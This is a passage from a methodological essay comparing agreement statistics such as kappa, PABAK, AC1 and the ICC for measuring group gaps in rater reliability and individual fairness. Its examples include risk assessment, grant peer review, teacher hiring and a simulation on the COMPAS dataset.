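The best argument for correcting for chance agreement is that the same level of agreement can be good in one group and poor in another. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, consider two raters who each say "yes" to 90 percent of cases. If they rated independently, they would agree on 82 percent. If they disagreed as often as possible, they would still agree on 80 percent, which is the observed agreement in group A. PABAK is 0.60 both for group A and for raters who disagree this often. Kappa for those raters is −0.11, which describes them much better.

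Kappa is also useful when researchers relate ratings to another variable, such as later reoffending. Rating errors tend to weaken the observed relationship, and *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* concluded that kappa can, under certain circumstances, indicate by how much. The article also discusses how strongly kappa depends on true prevalence.

Kilem Gwet, a statistician who devised a rival statistic, objects that Cohen's estimate of chance agreement uses all the ratings, as if the raters had assigned every one of them at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts this objection with a remark by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a homogeneous population. On their view, a low kappa in group B isn't a flaw in the statistic. If nearly everybody is low-risk, the officers have few differences to detect,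 and their ratings may fail to separate the few high-risk people from the rest.

Kappa measures how well the ratings tell people apart, and Kraemer and colleagues seem right about it for that purpose. But it can be nearly useless for finding out how often raters disagree. If one officer rates everyone in a group "low", kappa is exactly 0 whether the other officer disagrees about one person or ninety. Something similar happened in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), where two raters scored AI models on several attributes. On one attribute, they agreed about 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00.

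Kappa is also unstable when one category is rare. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, warn that its standard errors are then typically large. In data used by Kowalska and colleagues, two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and judged whether each eye made the dog unfit for breeding. They rarely found that it did. They disagreed on 1 of 58 right eyes, for a nearly perfect kappa of 0.91, and on 7 of 60 left eyes, for a very poor kappa of 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the left-eye data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "fit" and "unfit", kappa rose to 0.77 with the same number of disagreements. A reliability gap measured by kappa may therefore depend on a handful of people if a group is small and gets few "high" ratings.

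Räz also argues for adjusting for prevalence because, in criminal justice, differences between groups in predicted risk partly reflect historical inequalities, and he thinks kappa underestimates reliability for the group with the lower prevalence. This holds as long as "high" is the rarer rating. If officers rated 85 percent of a group "high", kappa would fall in the same way. He recommends that researchers report PABAK, PI and BI alongside kappa.

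Saying that kappa "underestimates" reliability assumes a true reliability that doesn't depend on prevalence, which PABAK's critics deny. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of neighbourhood ratings, cautions that PABAK ignores real differences in prevalence and shouldn't be read as measuring the same agreement as kappa. *Concordance between Self-Reports and Medicare Claims among Participants in a National Study* calls PABAK uninformative on its own because it describes a hypothetical situation without prevalence or bias effects. Both studies still report it alongside kappa. Vach and Gerke think kappa's critics have exaggerated its problems, since any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as agreement.

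The critics are right that PABAK is a poor correction for chance. If the officers rated group B independently, with 15 "high" ratings each, PABAK would still be 0.49. It also comes from a hypothetical table with 43 "high" and 43 "low" agreements. But PABAK can be calculated without that table as 2p_o − 1, which is observed agreement on a different scale, and the objection doesn't apply if we read it that way.

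### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is lower for group B in the example, at 0.45 compared with 0.60 for group A. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected between pairs of ratings drawn at random from both officers' pooled ratings. Because alpha pools the ratings, a difference in harshness between the officers doesn't raise it. Alpha is 0.17 for both of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables with 60 percent agreement. It can also be used with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

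Like PABAK, Gwet's AC1 is lower for group A, but the gap is wider, at 0.60 for group A and 0.81 for group B. AC1 has the same form as kappa but replaces p_c with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "high" ratings. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some people and toss a coin for the others, and he treats an even split between "high" and "low" as a sign that they tossed it often. An uneven split therefore lowers his estimate of chance agreement and raises AC1.

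Vach and Gerke object that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters disagree, so AC1 compares agreement with expected disagreement. For the two raters who contradict each other as often as possible, AC1 is 0.76, which seems a serious problem for a statistic meant to correct for chance. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, are more neutral. They hold that different ways of estimating chance agreement suit different questions, and that researchers should choose one before seeing which gives the most favourable result.

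### What the fairness argument requires

Although Räz recommends kappa for yes-or-no predictions, his own proposition points to a different statistic, a conclusion that neither of his papers draws. The rate of breaches in a group, as noted earlier, is 1 − p_o, and since PABAK is 2p_o − 1,

PABAK = 1 − 2 × (rate of breaches)

PABAK always ranks groups by their rate of breaches, and a gap in PABAK is twice the gap in breaches. In the example, the rates are 0.20 and 0.14, a difference of 0.06, and the PABAK values differ by 0.12. Kappa divides the rate of breaches by a quantity that depends on how often officers say "high", so it can rank the groups in the opposite order. By Räz's definition of unfairness, group A is worse off.

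In medical statistics, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) reach a similar view in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*. They argue that clinicians want to know how likely another rater is to give the same answer, which calls for an absolute measure, such as percentage agreement, whereas kappa is a relative one. A prisoner who wonders whether another officer would have rated him differently is asking the same question.

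There is little reason to use PABAK to count breaches either. "The officers disagreed about 20 in 100 people in group A and 14 in 100 in group B" is easier to understand than PABAK values of 0.60 and 0.72. The breach rate also works unchanged for three categories, such as low, medium and high, where PABAK's formula, 2p_o − 1, no longer applies.

Someone who prefers kappa might object that agreement by chance isn't fair treatment. Suppose each officer rates people "high" at random, choosing half of group A and 15 percent of group B. Two officers would disagree about 50 percent of A and 25.5 percent of B. The breach rate for B is about half the rate for A, although kappa is 0 for both groups. This is a good reason not to treat a gap in breaches as evidence that officers take less care over one group. But it doesn't show that the breaches are miscounted, because more people in group A would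 get a different prediction from a different officer.

The more serious limitation is that a low breach rate may hide frequent disagreement about the few people who get the rarer rating. In group B, officer r rates 15 people "high", and officer s agrees about only 8 of them. In group A, r rates 50 people "high", and s agrees about 40. So when someone is rated "high", the chance that the other officer would have said "low" is 47 percent in group B and 20 percent in group A. For "low" ratings, the chance of a different answer is 8 percent in B and 20 percent in A. Group B has fewer breaches overall because most of its members get "low" ratings, on which the officers rarely differ. If a "high" rating is what keeps people in prison, whether someone rated "high" stays there depends more on the choice of officer in B than in A.

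Positive agreement, 2a/(2a + b + c), is lower in group B than in group A (0.53 versus 0.80), but negative agreement, 2d/(2d + b + c), is higher (0.92 versus 0.80). Agreement on the dogs' left eyes also differed by category, at 94 percent on "fit" but only 22 percent on "unfit". Shankar and Bangdiwala include an even more extreme table, in which two raters both say "yes" to 90 of 100 cases, disagree about the other 10, and never agree on a "no". For that table, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. If the "no" cases were the patients who needed treatment, these figures would be badly misleading, since the raters may be failing to detect those patients.

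Ignoring agreement on the common rating would also be a mistake. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, most of which they rightly leave unticked. They argue that the value of such agreement depends on whether the raters really considered each case and whether confirming an absence is worth as much as confirming a presence. A "low" rating can get someone out of prison, so consistency about it matters to the people who receive it.

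The simplest safeguard is to publish the four counts a, b, c and d for each group. Readers could then calculate every statistic in this dispute themselves, rather than rely on a researcher's choice of statistic to learn which group is worse off.

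## Measuring a group difference in numerical ratings

Many raters give a number, such as a score from 1 to 9 for a grant proposal, instead of a category. Two raters often differ by a point or two, so the size of the gap matters. Researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated. The ICC has much the same weakness as kappa, because it can be lower for one group even when raters disagree about its members by no more points than about anyone else.

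### What goes into a rating

The simplest model treats each rating as a sum:

Y_ij = μ_g + γ_i + ε_ij

Y_ij is the jth rating of person i, who belongs to group g, and μ_g is the group's mean. The person effect, γ_i, is the person's true rating minus the group mean, and ε_ij is the error in this rating. If the women in a sample average 5 points and one woman's true rating is 6, her person effect is 1. If a rater gives her an 8, the error is 2.

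Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that in classical test theory a "true" score is the average someone would get over many repetitions of the same procedure, which may differ from the score they deserve. If every rater marks women down by a point, the model includes that deduction in the women's mean and doesn't count it as error.

The person effects in a group have a variance σ_γ², the between-person variance, and the errors have a variance σ_ε². The ICC is

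ICC = σ_γ² / (σ_γ² + σ_ε²)

The ICC is 1 if raters make no errors and 0 if the ratings contain only error. Under this model, it also equals the correlation between two raters' scores for the same people. If a decision rests on the average of n ratings, the error variance in the formula shrinks to σ_ε²/n, which raises the ICC. A single-rater ICC of 0.34 becomes 0.61 with three raters, so an ICC means little unless the researcher says how many ratings were averaged.

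### How the ICC can mislead

Here are three invented groups, all rated on the same scale:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-person variance | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Error variance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ICC | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average difference between two raters, in points | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |

Raters make errors of the same size when rating groups 1 and 2, but the ICC is lower for group 2, only because its members are more alike. Groups 1 and 3 have the same ICC, although two raters typically differ by 1.60 points when rating the same person in group 3 and by 1.13 points in group 1.

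The last row follows from a subtraction. When raters r and s score the same person, the group mean and the person effect are the same in both scores, so they cancel:

Y_ir − Y_is = ε_ir − ε_is

If the errors are independent, this difference has a variance of 2σ_ε². If they also follow a normal distribution, its average size is 2σ_ε/√π, or about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the errors.

If D in Räz's argument is the difference in points and d(i, i) = 0, the average breach of individual fairness in a group is the average difference between two raters of the same person. This average depends on the error variance, not on the between-person variance. The error variance is therefore the first thing to check when asking whether raters treat the members of one group less consistently.

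Real data include a case close to the comparison of groups 1 and 3. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed reviewers' ratings of Austrian research proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. In one of their models, the ICC was nearly the same for the social sciences (0.23) and the natural sciences (0.21). But their variance estimates imply an error variance of about 243 for the social sciences and 134 for the natural sciences. By the formula above, two reviewers would differ by about 18 points on a typical social science proposal and 13 points on a typical natural science proposal.

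The ICC is still the better guide to whether ratings put people in the right order. If two randomly chosen members of the same group each get a single rating, the model implies that the person with the higher true rating gets the higher score 75 percent of the time when the ICC is 0.50, and 70 percent of the time when it is 0.33. So if the women in group 2 competed only with each other for a scholarship, the committee would pick the wrong one more often than in group 1, even though its rating errors were no larger. This disadvantages the women who lose out, but it happens because the candidates' true ratings are closer together, not because the committee rates them less consistently.

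Error variance has its own weakness because it depends on the scale. Lee and Harris warn against comparing standard errors across different scoring procedures, and note that a nonlinear conversion between scales can change the results markedly. Even on a single scale, errors may be larger at some points than at others. For example, a rater can't overrate someone whose true rating is the maximum. If one group's ratings cluster near the top of the scale, its error variance may be small for that reason alone.

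As with yes-or-no predictions, the smaller disagreement would be real, but it wouldn't show that raters had taken more care over that group. To check, a researcher can estimate the error at each score level (the conditional standard error of measurement) and compare members of the two groups with similar scores.

### Restricted range

The ICC also falls when a sample leaves out part of the range that raters normally see. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) discusses an earlier study in which reviewers rated 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. The study's estimate of the ICC was exactly zero. The proposals came from roughly the top 18 percent, so there may have been little difference in quality for the reviewers to detect, yet other researchers cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

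A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| Person | Rater r | Rater s | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

With two ratings per person, half the average squared difference estimates the error variance. Here it is (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/8 = 1.25. The estimate of the between-person variance is the variance of the four averages, 10.17, minus the part due to error, 1.25/2, which gives 9.54. The ICC is therefore 9.54/(9.54 + 1.25), or 0.88.

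Suppose an agency keeps data only on people 1 and 2. The raters differ by 2 points on one and 1 point on the other, as they did for people 3 and 4, so half the average squared difference is still 1.25. But the variance of the averages is now only 0.125. Subtracting 0.625 gives a negative number, and since a variance can't be negative, standard software reports zero. The ICC drops from 0.88 to 0 even though no rating has changed.

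Erosheva and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all quality levels. The single-rater ICC was 0.34 for the whole sample, but the estimate was exactly zero whenever they kept less than the top-rated 69 percent of applications. They also note that the estimate can be zero even when the true value is above zero, especially with only two or three ratings per proposal. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each variance, avoid estimates of exactly zero.

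Their exercise probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because they ranked the applications by the same ratings they then used to estimate the ICC. Applications with identical average ratings can still differ in true quality. If the average of three ratings has an ICC of 0.61, then under the model about 39 percent of the original variance in quality would remain among such applications, yet the estimated ICC would be zero. Reliability studies should therefore avoid choosing people for a second rating based on their first.

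Range restriction is a particular problem when comparing groups, because selection may affect them differently. Suppose an employer screens job applicants before two raters score those who remain, and the screening is stricter for women. The remaining women will tend to be more alike than the remaining men, so their ICC will tend to be lower even if the raters treat everyone the same. Statistical corrections for range restriction assume that errors are equally large in the restricted and full samples. Erosheva and colleagues think that peer review most likely violates this assumption.

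They offer a simple alternative, estimating the error variance itself, and credit the idea to a reviewer of their paper. They suggest that in a fair peer review this variance would be similar across characteristics such as gender and race. This is close to what Räz's definition of unfairness requires, although they arrive at it from statistical problems with the ICC rather than from a theory of fairness.

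### Testing for a gap

The most common method is to split the sample by group and estimate an ICC for each part. This is easy, but it doesn't test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would produce. Readers often compare the confidence intervals by eye, which can mislead them.

Martinková, Goldhaber and Erosheva, in *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, studied teacher hiring in Spokane, Washington, where raters scored written applications on a 54-point scale. The ICC was 0.51 for applicants who had already taught or trained in the district and 0.42 for those who had not, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45–0.57 and 0.36–0.49. The interval for the difference ran from 0.03 to 0.14, which excludes zero, so there is evidence of a gap even though the two groups' intervals overlap.

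These figures come from one joint model of all 3,474 ratings. Some variances in the model, such as the variance in raters' harshness, could differ between insiders and outsiders, while others were the same for both. A joint model can also use people who change groups, like the 51 applicants who were outsiders for some ratings and insiders for others. According to the study, it can detect gaps that separate estimates miss. However, the researcher has to decide which variances the groups share. This model used the same residual variance for both groups, so any difference in error could appear only as a difference in how much raters varied in harshness.

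The Spokane results also show why the ICC alone isn't enough to measure a group difference. The standard error of a single rating was 5.46 points for insiders and 6.05 for outsiders, so two raters would differ by about 6.2 points on average when rating an insider and 6.8 when rating an outsider. If the outsiders had had the insiders' error variance, their ICC would have been about 0.47 instead of 0.42. By this rough calculation, only about half of the gap in the ICC came from larger errors, and the rest arose because the outsiders were more alike than the insiders.

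Mutz and colleagues used a different method, second-order generalized estimating equations. It fits three regressions at once, for the mean rating, the total variance and the ICC, and each can have its own explanatory variables. Unlike separate estimates for each gender, this method can distinguish the effect of an applicant's gender from that of their age or field.

Mutz and colleagues first used a model that let the ICC differ between fields but assumed the same total variance for all of them. It estimated the ICC for the social sciences at 0.34. When they let the total variance differ as well, the estimate fell to 0.23. Ratings in the social sciences varied more than average, and the first model could account for this only through a higher ICC. The gap between fields in that model was therefore largely a product of its equal-variance assumption.

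They note that in 2012 there was a lack of simulation studies on how the method behaves with different sample sizes, and no established criterion for choosing between models. The method is also a little indirect for questions of individual fairness. Error variance isn't one of the three quantities it models, so a researcher has to calculate it by multiplying the total variance by one minus the ICC.

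Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec (2022), in *Assessing Inter-Rater Reliability with Heterogeneous Variance Components Models*, model the error variance directly. In their approach, the standard deviation of the errors and that of the person effects each have an equation of their own:

σ_ε,i = α_ε · exp(β_ε u_i)

σ_γ,i = α_γ · exp(β_γ v_i)

Here u_i and v_i are characteristics of the person, such as gender, and the α's are overall levels. The exponential function keeps both standard deviations positive. If u_i is 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, exp(β_ε) is the ratio of the women's error standard deviation to the men's. The two are equal when β_ε = 0, and when β_ε = 0.2 the women's is about 22 percent larger, so their error variance is about 1.5 times the men's.

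The groups may or may not differ in their means, between-person variances and error variances, which gives eight possible models. The method compares these models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, so a value of 7 means that the data are seven times as probable under the first model. Researchers can then weigh the evidence for a difference in error variance across all eight models instead of picking one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no difference. Its value depends on a prior assumption about how large the difference is likely to be, so researchers should vary that assumption to check whether their conclusion holds.

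This seems the best method for studying fairness, mainly because it separates the variance between applicants from the error variance, which the ICC combines. In the grant-review data that Martinková and colleagues analysed, less experienced applicants had a lower ICC than experienced ones when the model allowed for the two groups' different average ratings, and a higher ICC when it didn't. The less experienced applicants' error variance was larger in both versions of the model.

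### How many people a study needs

Martinková and colleagues tested their method on simulated ratings, where they knew the right answer. They combined ten scenarios with four group sizes and either three or five ratings per person, and generated 1,000 datasets for each of the 80 conditions. In some scenarios, the error variance of one group was 1.5 times that of the other. In one scenario, as with groups 1 and 3 above, both variances were larger in the same group and the ICCs were equal.

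With three ratings per person, these are the shares of datasets in which the evidence pointed the right way:

| People per group | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variances differ | 40% | 59% | 81% | 97% |
| Error variances are equal | 91% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Between-person variances differ | 28% | 32% | 40% | 54% |

With 25 people in each group, the method missed a true difference in error variance more often than it found one. A study of that size that reports no gap therefore provides very little evidence that none exists. The table also counts any evidence in the right direction as a detection, however weak, so the detection rates would be lower under a stricter standard.

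Differences in between-person variance were much harder to detect, which is another reason not to rely on the ICC. With 25 people per group, the typical error in an estimated ICC was about 0.10, even with the more accurate estimation method. In some scenarios the true ICCs were 0.50 and 0.40, so the typical error was as large as the difference between the groups.

The simulation doesn't cover studies with only two ratings per person, which are common. By a rough calculation with the standard F test for comparing two variances, such a study would need about 190 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an error variance 1.5 times as large in one group as in the other, at the usual 5 percent level. With three ratings per person, it would need about 95 people per group, which reduces the total number of ratings per group from 380 to 285. The total falls because a person with n ratings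 contributes n − 1 independent pieces of information about error, so a third rating of the same person adds as much as two ratings of someone new.

Adding raters is useful if one group is small. An agency that has assessed only 50 women can't produce 150 more, but it can send the files of those 50 to extra raters. Five ratings of each woman would provide as much information about error as two ratings each of 200 women. But this calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed, with the same variance for everyone in a group. If raters disagree much more about a few of the women than about the rest, more ratings of the same 50 won't show how common such cases are.

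Adding people to the larger group helps far less. The Dutch study had ten women and 65 men, so it would have had a good chance of detecting a difference in error variance only if the women's was nearly four times the men's.

### Designing the study

The researcher must first decide what a second rating should repeat. Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a repetition is right for every purpose, and that the researcher must choose which conditions may vary. For individual fairness, the second rating should repeat everything that could change if another rater handled the case, which usually includes the interview. The two ratings must be independent, and the people rated should be a random sample of everyone the procedure covers.

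The simple model counts a rater's general harshness as part of the error, so both groups need comparable raters. The best way to ensure this is to assign raters at random and have every rater rate members of both groups. Recording who gave each rating, as the Spokane district did for its 137 raters, also helps because the model can then estimate harshness separately.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. Suppose the same two officers rate 400 people, and one of them is harsh towards women but not men. The two officers' scores will differ more for women than for men, and the study will find a clear gap. But two other officers might not produce that gap. A study with many raters supports a more general conclusion.

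The researcher also needs enough people in the smaller group, which is harder when groups intersect. A study with 200 women and 200 men may include only 20 Black women. Comparing women with men and Black people with White people would not reveal a problem specific to Black women. A model with separate terms for gender and race would not reveal it either, because it assumes that their effects on the errors multiply. If the errors are 10 percent larger for women and 10 percent larger for Black people, the model will estimate that they are 21 percent larger for Black women, even if the actual difference is smaller or larger. Estimating the actual difference requires an additional term for the combination and enough Black women in the sample.

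Each extra term also increases the number of possible models, from eight with one characteristic to 64 with two, and to 512 with a term for their combination. Martinková and colleagues simulated only one division into two groups, so their figures are at best a lower limit for studies like this.

Confounders are other characteristics that might explain a gap. In the NIH data, for example, an apparent difference in error variance between women's and men's proposals largely disappeared once the model included career stage. Researchers should measure such characteristics in advance and fit the model both with and without them.

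Reporting only the adjusted result would be a mistake. If raters are less consistent about early-career applicants, and a larger share of the women are early-career, then women as a group do face larger errors. Each breach of individual fairness affects the woman concerned as much as it would if gender were the cause. The unadjusted figure measures how much inconsistency each group experiences, while the adjusted figure helps an agency decide what to change, which here would be how it handles early-career applicants.

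### What to report

American professional standards for testing already recommend that test publishers provide reliability estimates for each relevant subgroup as soon as feasible. Possible subgroups include those defined by race, ethnicity and gender. The standards also recommend reporting each subgroup's standard error of measurement (the standard deviation of the errors) alongside any coefficient such as the ICC, because differences in how much people vary within a group affect the standard error less than the coefficient, as groups 1 and 2 illustrate. They call for an investigation if there is credible evidence that the errors at particular score levels differ substantially between subgroups.

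The weak point is the condition that samples must be large enough. This makes statistical sense, because an estimate from ten people is close to worthless, but a developer who never collects enough data on a minority may never have to report on it. The 2014 edition is the latest English one in the *Open Access files*, which AERA, APA and NCME, the three associations that publish the standards, provide online. AERA and NCME say a joint committee has been working on a revision. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, also requires reports of reliability between raters whenever scoring involves judgement.

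A useful report on a reliability gap would give the number of people and ratings in each group, the mean, both variances, and the ICC for as many raters as the real procedure uses. It would also include an interval for the difference in error variance between the groups, since separate intervals for each group can't replace it. If the study is too small to detect a difference large enough to matter, the report should state this instead of saying that no gap was found.

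Most people outside statistics find a variance hard to interpret, so it helps to translate the result into points or decisions. One option is to report the average difference between two raters. Erosheva and colleagues suggest another, the probability that someone whose true rating is above the cut-off will pass. If a person's true rating is half a point above the cut-off and the decision depends on the average of three ratings, an error variance of 1, as in group 1, gives them a 19 percent chance of falling below the cut-off. With an error variance of 2, as in group 3, the chance is 27 percent, although the ICC is the same for both groups.

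## How equal mistakes can affect groups unequally

Raters can be equally careful about two groups and still produce more wrong results for one of them. Suppose officers score people in whole points, and a score of 5 or more counts as "high" risk. Everyone has a 10 percent chance of getting a score one point too high and a 10 percent chance of getting a score one point too low. A mistake changes the result only when someone with a true score of 4 gets a point too many or someone with a true score of 5 gets a point too few. If 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have a true score of 4 or 5, mistakes change the result for 3 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men.

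The error variance is 0.2 in both groups, so a researcher who compared only the scores would find no gap. The average breach of individual fairness is the same for women and men if D is the difference in points, but it is three times as large for women if D is 1 for different categories and 0 for the same category.

The ratio stays the same if both officers make such mistakes. They then disagree about 18 percent of the people with a 4 or a 5, which is 5.4 percent of all the women and 1.8 percent of all the men.

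### Who is close to the cut-off

*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), a study of machine-learning classifiers, measures this kind of exposure by plotting the share of people who lie farther than a given distance from the cut-off, for a range of distances. The range matters because larger mistakes can change the results of more people. A two-point mistake can also affect someone with a 3 or a 6, so the group with more people right at the cut-off isn't always the one that large mistakes hurt most. An agency could draw this plot for each group before paying for any second ratings, because it needs only one rating per person. But the plot wouldn't show how many mistakes the raters make.

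Exposure also depends on the formula. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group, such as a racial group, lies much closer to the cut-off than everyone else. It notes that some classifiers have this bias and others don't, even on the same data, and gives an example of two that differ in it although both get every case right. Moving the cut-off can also change who is exposed. If the agency raised it from 5 to 8, the people at risk would be those with a 7 or an 8, and more of them might be men.

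*Decision-centric fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking fairness across the range of cut-offs an organisation might use, because cut-offs change with budgets. The paper examines whether groups receive a resource equally often, but its advice applies equally well to reliability gaps.

Something similar happens when an agency has a fixed budget instead of a fixed cut-off. In *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei (2026) simulated a programme that divides a budget according to predicted outcomes, while giving both groups the same predicted benefit per person. The predictions had errors of the same size in both groups. According to Osei's derivation, when errors are small, the gap in true benefit between the groups depends only on the few people at the margin of the budget. In the simulation, the group with the lower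 outcomes fell further behind in true benefit as the errors grew, until the gap levelled off. The average gap was about the same with 500 people as with 8,000, so small samples didn't cause it.

### The COMPAS simulation

Real data on how reliably officers fill in risk instruments are scarce, so Räz simulated a second rater. He used ProPublica's dataset on defendants in Broward County, Florida. His version covers 6,167 people, 2,100 categorized as "White" and 4,067 as "non-White", and records whether police rearrested them within two years.

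As a stand-in for a risk instrument, Räz used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. He split the defendants into five parts and made predictions for each part with a model that he had trained on the other four. The original records served as rater r. To create rater s, he copied the records and added random errors:

- He reversed each yes-or-no feature (felony charge, misdemeanour charge and sex) with probability p.
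- With the same probability, he added a random whole number to each numerical feature (age, three counts of juvenile offences, and the number of prior offences). He drew these numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, 5 or 10, and rounded them.
- He left race and the age categories unchanged.

He raised p from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01, using the same p for both groups. At each step he compared the two sets of predictions separately for White and non-White defendants, and averaged the results over the five parts. He calculated kappa and PABAK from the yes-or-no predictions and the ICC from the predicted probabilities. He chose a version of the ICC that counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement, because a rater who is always two points harsher will push people over a cut-off even if everyone stays in the same order.

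This is the group whose predictions were less reliable by each statistic:

| Variance of the numerical errors | Kappa | PABAK | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no systematic gap | non-White | White |
| 5 | mostly White, by a small margin | non-White | White |
| 10 | White | non-White | White |

The same errors affected the two groups differently, but which group was worse off depends on the statistic. PABAK falls as the share of people whose prediction changes rises, so its lower value for non-White defendants means that a larger share of them got a different prediction from the second rater. Under Räz's definition of individual unfairness, they were worse off.

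### Why the statistics disagree

Suppose that in the opening example, 50 percent of the women but only 6 percent of the men have a true score of 5 or more, and in each group as many people have a 4 as have a 5. One officer makes no mistakes and the other makes the mistakes described above. PABAK is lower for the women (0.94) than for the men (0.98), because the mistakes change 3 percent of the women's results and 1 percent of the men's. The order reverses for kappa, which is 0.94 for the women but 0.91 for the men, because nearly all of the men are "low".

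In the simulation, the non-White defendants resemble these women and the White defendants resemble the men. Räz checked this by adjusting kappa for one factor at a time. Adjusting for the raters' difference in harshness left kappa almost unchanged, while adjusting for prevalence brought it close to PABAK. The prevalence adjustment was small for non-White defendants and larger for White defendants, who had fewer "high" predictions. This part of the explanation is well supported.

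White defendants had lower predicted probabilities on average, and he suggests that this may have lowered their ICC, though he stresses that this is a conjecture. He cites an empirical study in which the ICC rose as prevalence approached 50 percent. But near the bottom of the scale, there is less room for people to differ and for errors to move them, so a low average could in principle push the ICC either way. Reporting the between-person variance and the error variance for each group would have helped settle this.

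It is also a conjecture that more non-White defendants' predictions changed because more of them were close to the cut-off. Räz attributes the gap to differences in the groups' features, which he traces to historical inequalities, but doesn't count how many people in each group were near the cut-off. The cut-off explanation is plausible because kappa and PABAK were close for non-White defendants, which suggests their predictions were fairly evenly split between "high" and "low". A group like that often has many members near the middle, but it doesn't have to, because half of them could have very high scores and half very low ones.

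### Checks and limits

Some of the simulated errors produced impossible values, such as a negative number of prior offences. Räz therefore repeated the simulation with minimum values of 18 for age and 0 for the counts. Reliability rose slightly in both groups. He considers the results qualitatively similar to the earlier ones, and concludes that his findings don't depend on the details of the errors. That seems a little too strong, because the PABAK gap, which matters most for his definition of unfairness, closed in this version as the numerical errors grew. The gap therefore depends partly on whether the simulation allows impossible values.

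He also added errors to only some of the features. With errors in the yes-or-no features alone, the PABAK gap was larger than before and kappa showed no systematic gap. With errors in the numerical features alone, the results were more erratic, but which group had lower reliability still depended on whether he used kappa or PABAK. As these errors grew, the gap in kappa widened slightly and the gap in PABAK narrowed. Mistakes about the charge and the defendant's sex thus seem to account for much, but not all, of the PABAK gap.

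The dataset has 13 input features, mostly facts such as age and criminal record. It is not the COMPAS questionnaire, which has more than 130 items, and it includes none of the judgements about attitudes on which officers tend to disagree most. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) notes that critics have faulted the dataset for errors and biases in its measurements. The simulation treats these flawed records as one of its two raters.

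The errors are artificial too. Räz calls his scheme somewhat ad hoc and recommends treating the results with caution. Because he changed some features and left related ones alone, the simulated second rater could record a new age without changing the age category, which a careful officer wouldn't do. Real errors may also be larger for people with long criminal records because there is more to miscount. If one group has longer records on average, giving both groups the same errors would understate the difference between them. Because the simulation assumes that raters make equally many mistakes about each group, it can't show whether they actually make more about one.

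Räz treats a gap as systematic if it appears across most levels of p, without relying on significance tests. This is a reasonable way to rule out a fluke at a single level. But he used the same defendants and the same five models at all 30 levels above zero, so the results at those levels aren't independent confirmations of the gap.

Räz reports a comparison only between White and non-White people. The non-White category combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants, among others, and a gap could be much larger for one of these groups than for the rest. The data would also allow comparing women and men, but Räz doesn't report this.

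He proposes a good way to make such simulations more realistic. A researcher could have two officers rate a small, representative sample, measure how often they disagree on each item, and reproduce that pattern of errors in a much larger dataset. This would take far less work than rating thousands of people twice, but the sample would have to be large enough to show whether the errors differ between groups.

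### Would simpler instruments help?

Räz suggests that instruments with fewer features might be more reliable, since there would be fewer opportunities for mistakes. He cites Dressel and Farid (2018), who found that a model with just two features was as accurate as COMPAS. He didn't test this suggestion, and he warns that each remaining feature would matter more, so mistakes about it would too.

To see why that warning is important, suppose an instrument adds up ten items, each with a 20 percent chance of being off by one point in either direction. If the errors are independent, 89 percent of people have at least one wrong item, but many errors cancel out and the error variance of the total is only 2. A second instrument uses a single item with the same chance of error and multiplies it by ten. Only 20 percent of people have a wrong score, but each wrong score is off by ten points and the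 error variance is 20. Which instrument changes more decisions depends on how many people are within a point or two of the cut-off and how many are within ten. A change that makes the instrument more reliable for one group could therefore make it less reliable for another.

Choosing items that officers can check easily would probably help more than using fewer items. But an item that officers rarely disagree on can still disadvantage one group for other reasons, as a record of past arrests might.

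### When a formula learns from noisy ratings

Räz trained his models on the original records and added errors only afterwards, so the errors did not change the formula. In practice, developers often fit a formula to ratings that already contain errors, which changes the formula. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows that fitting a formula to such ratings can harm one group more than another even if the errors are equally large for everyone, the outcomes are recorded correctly and data is unlimited.

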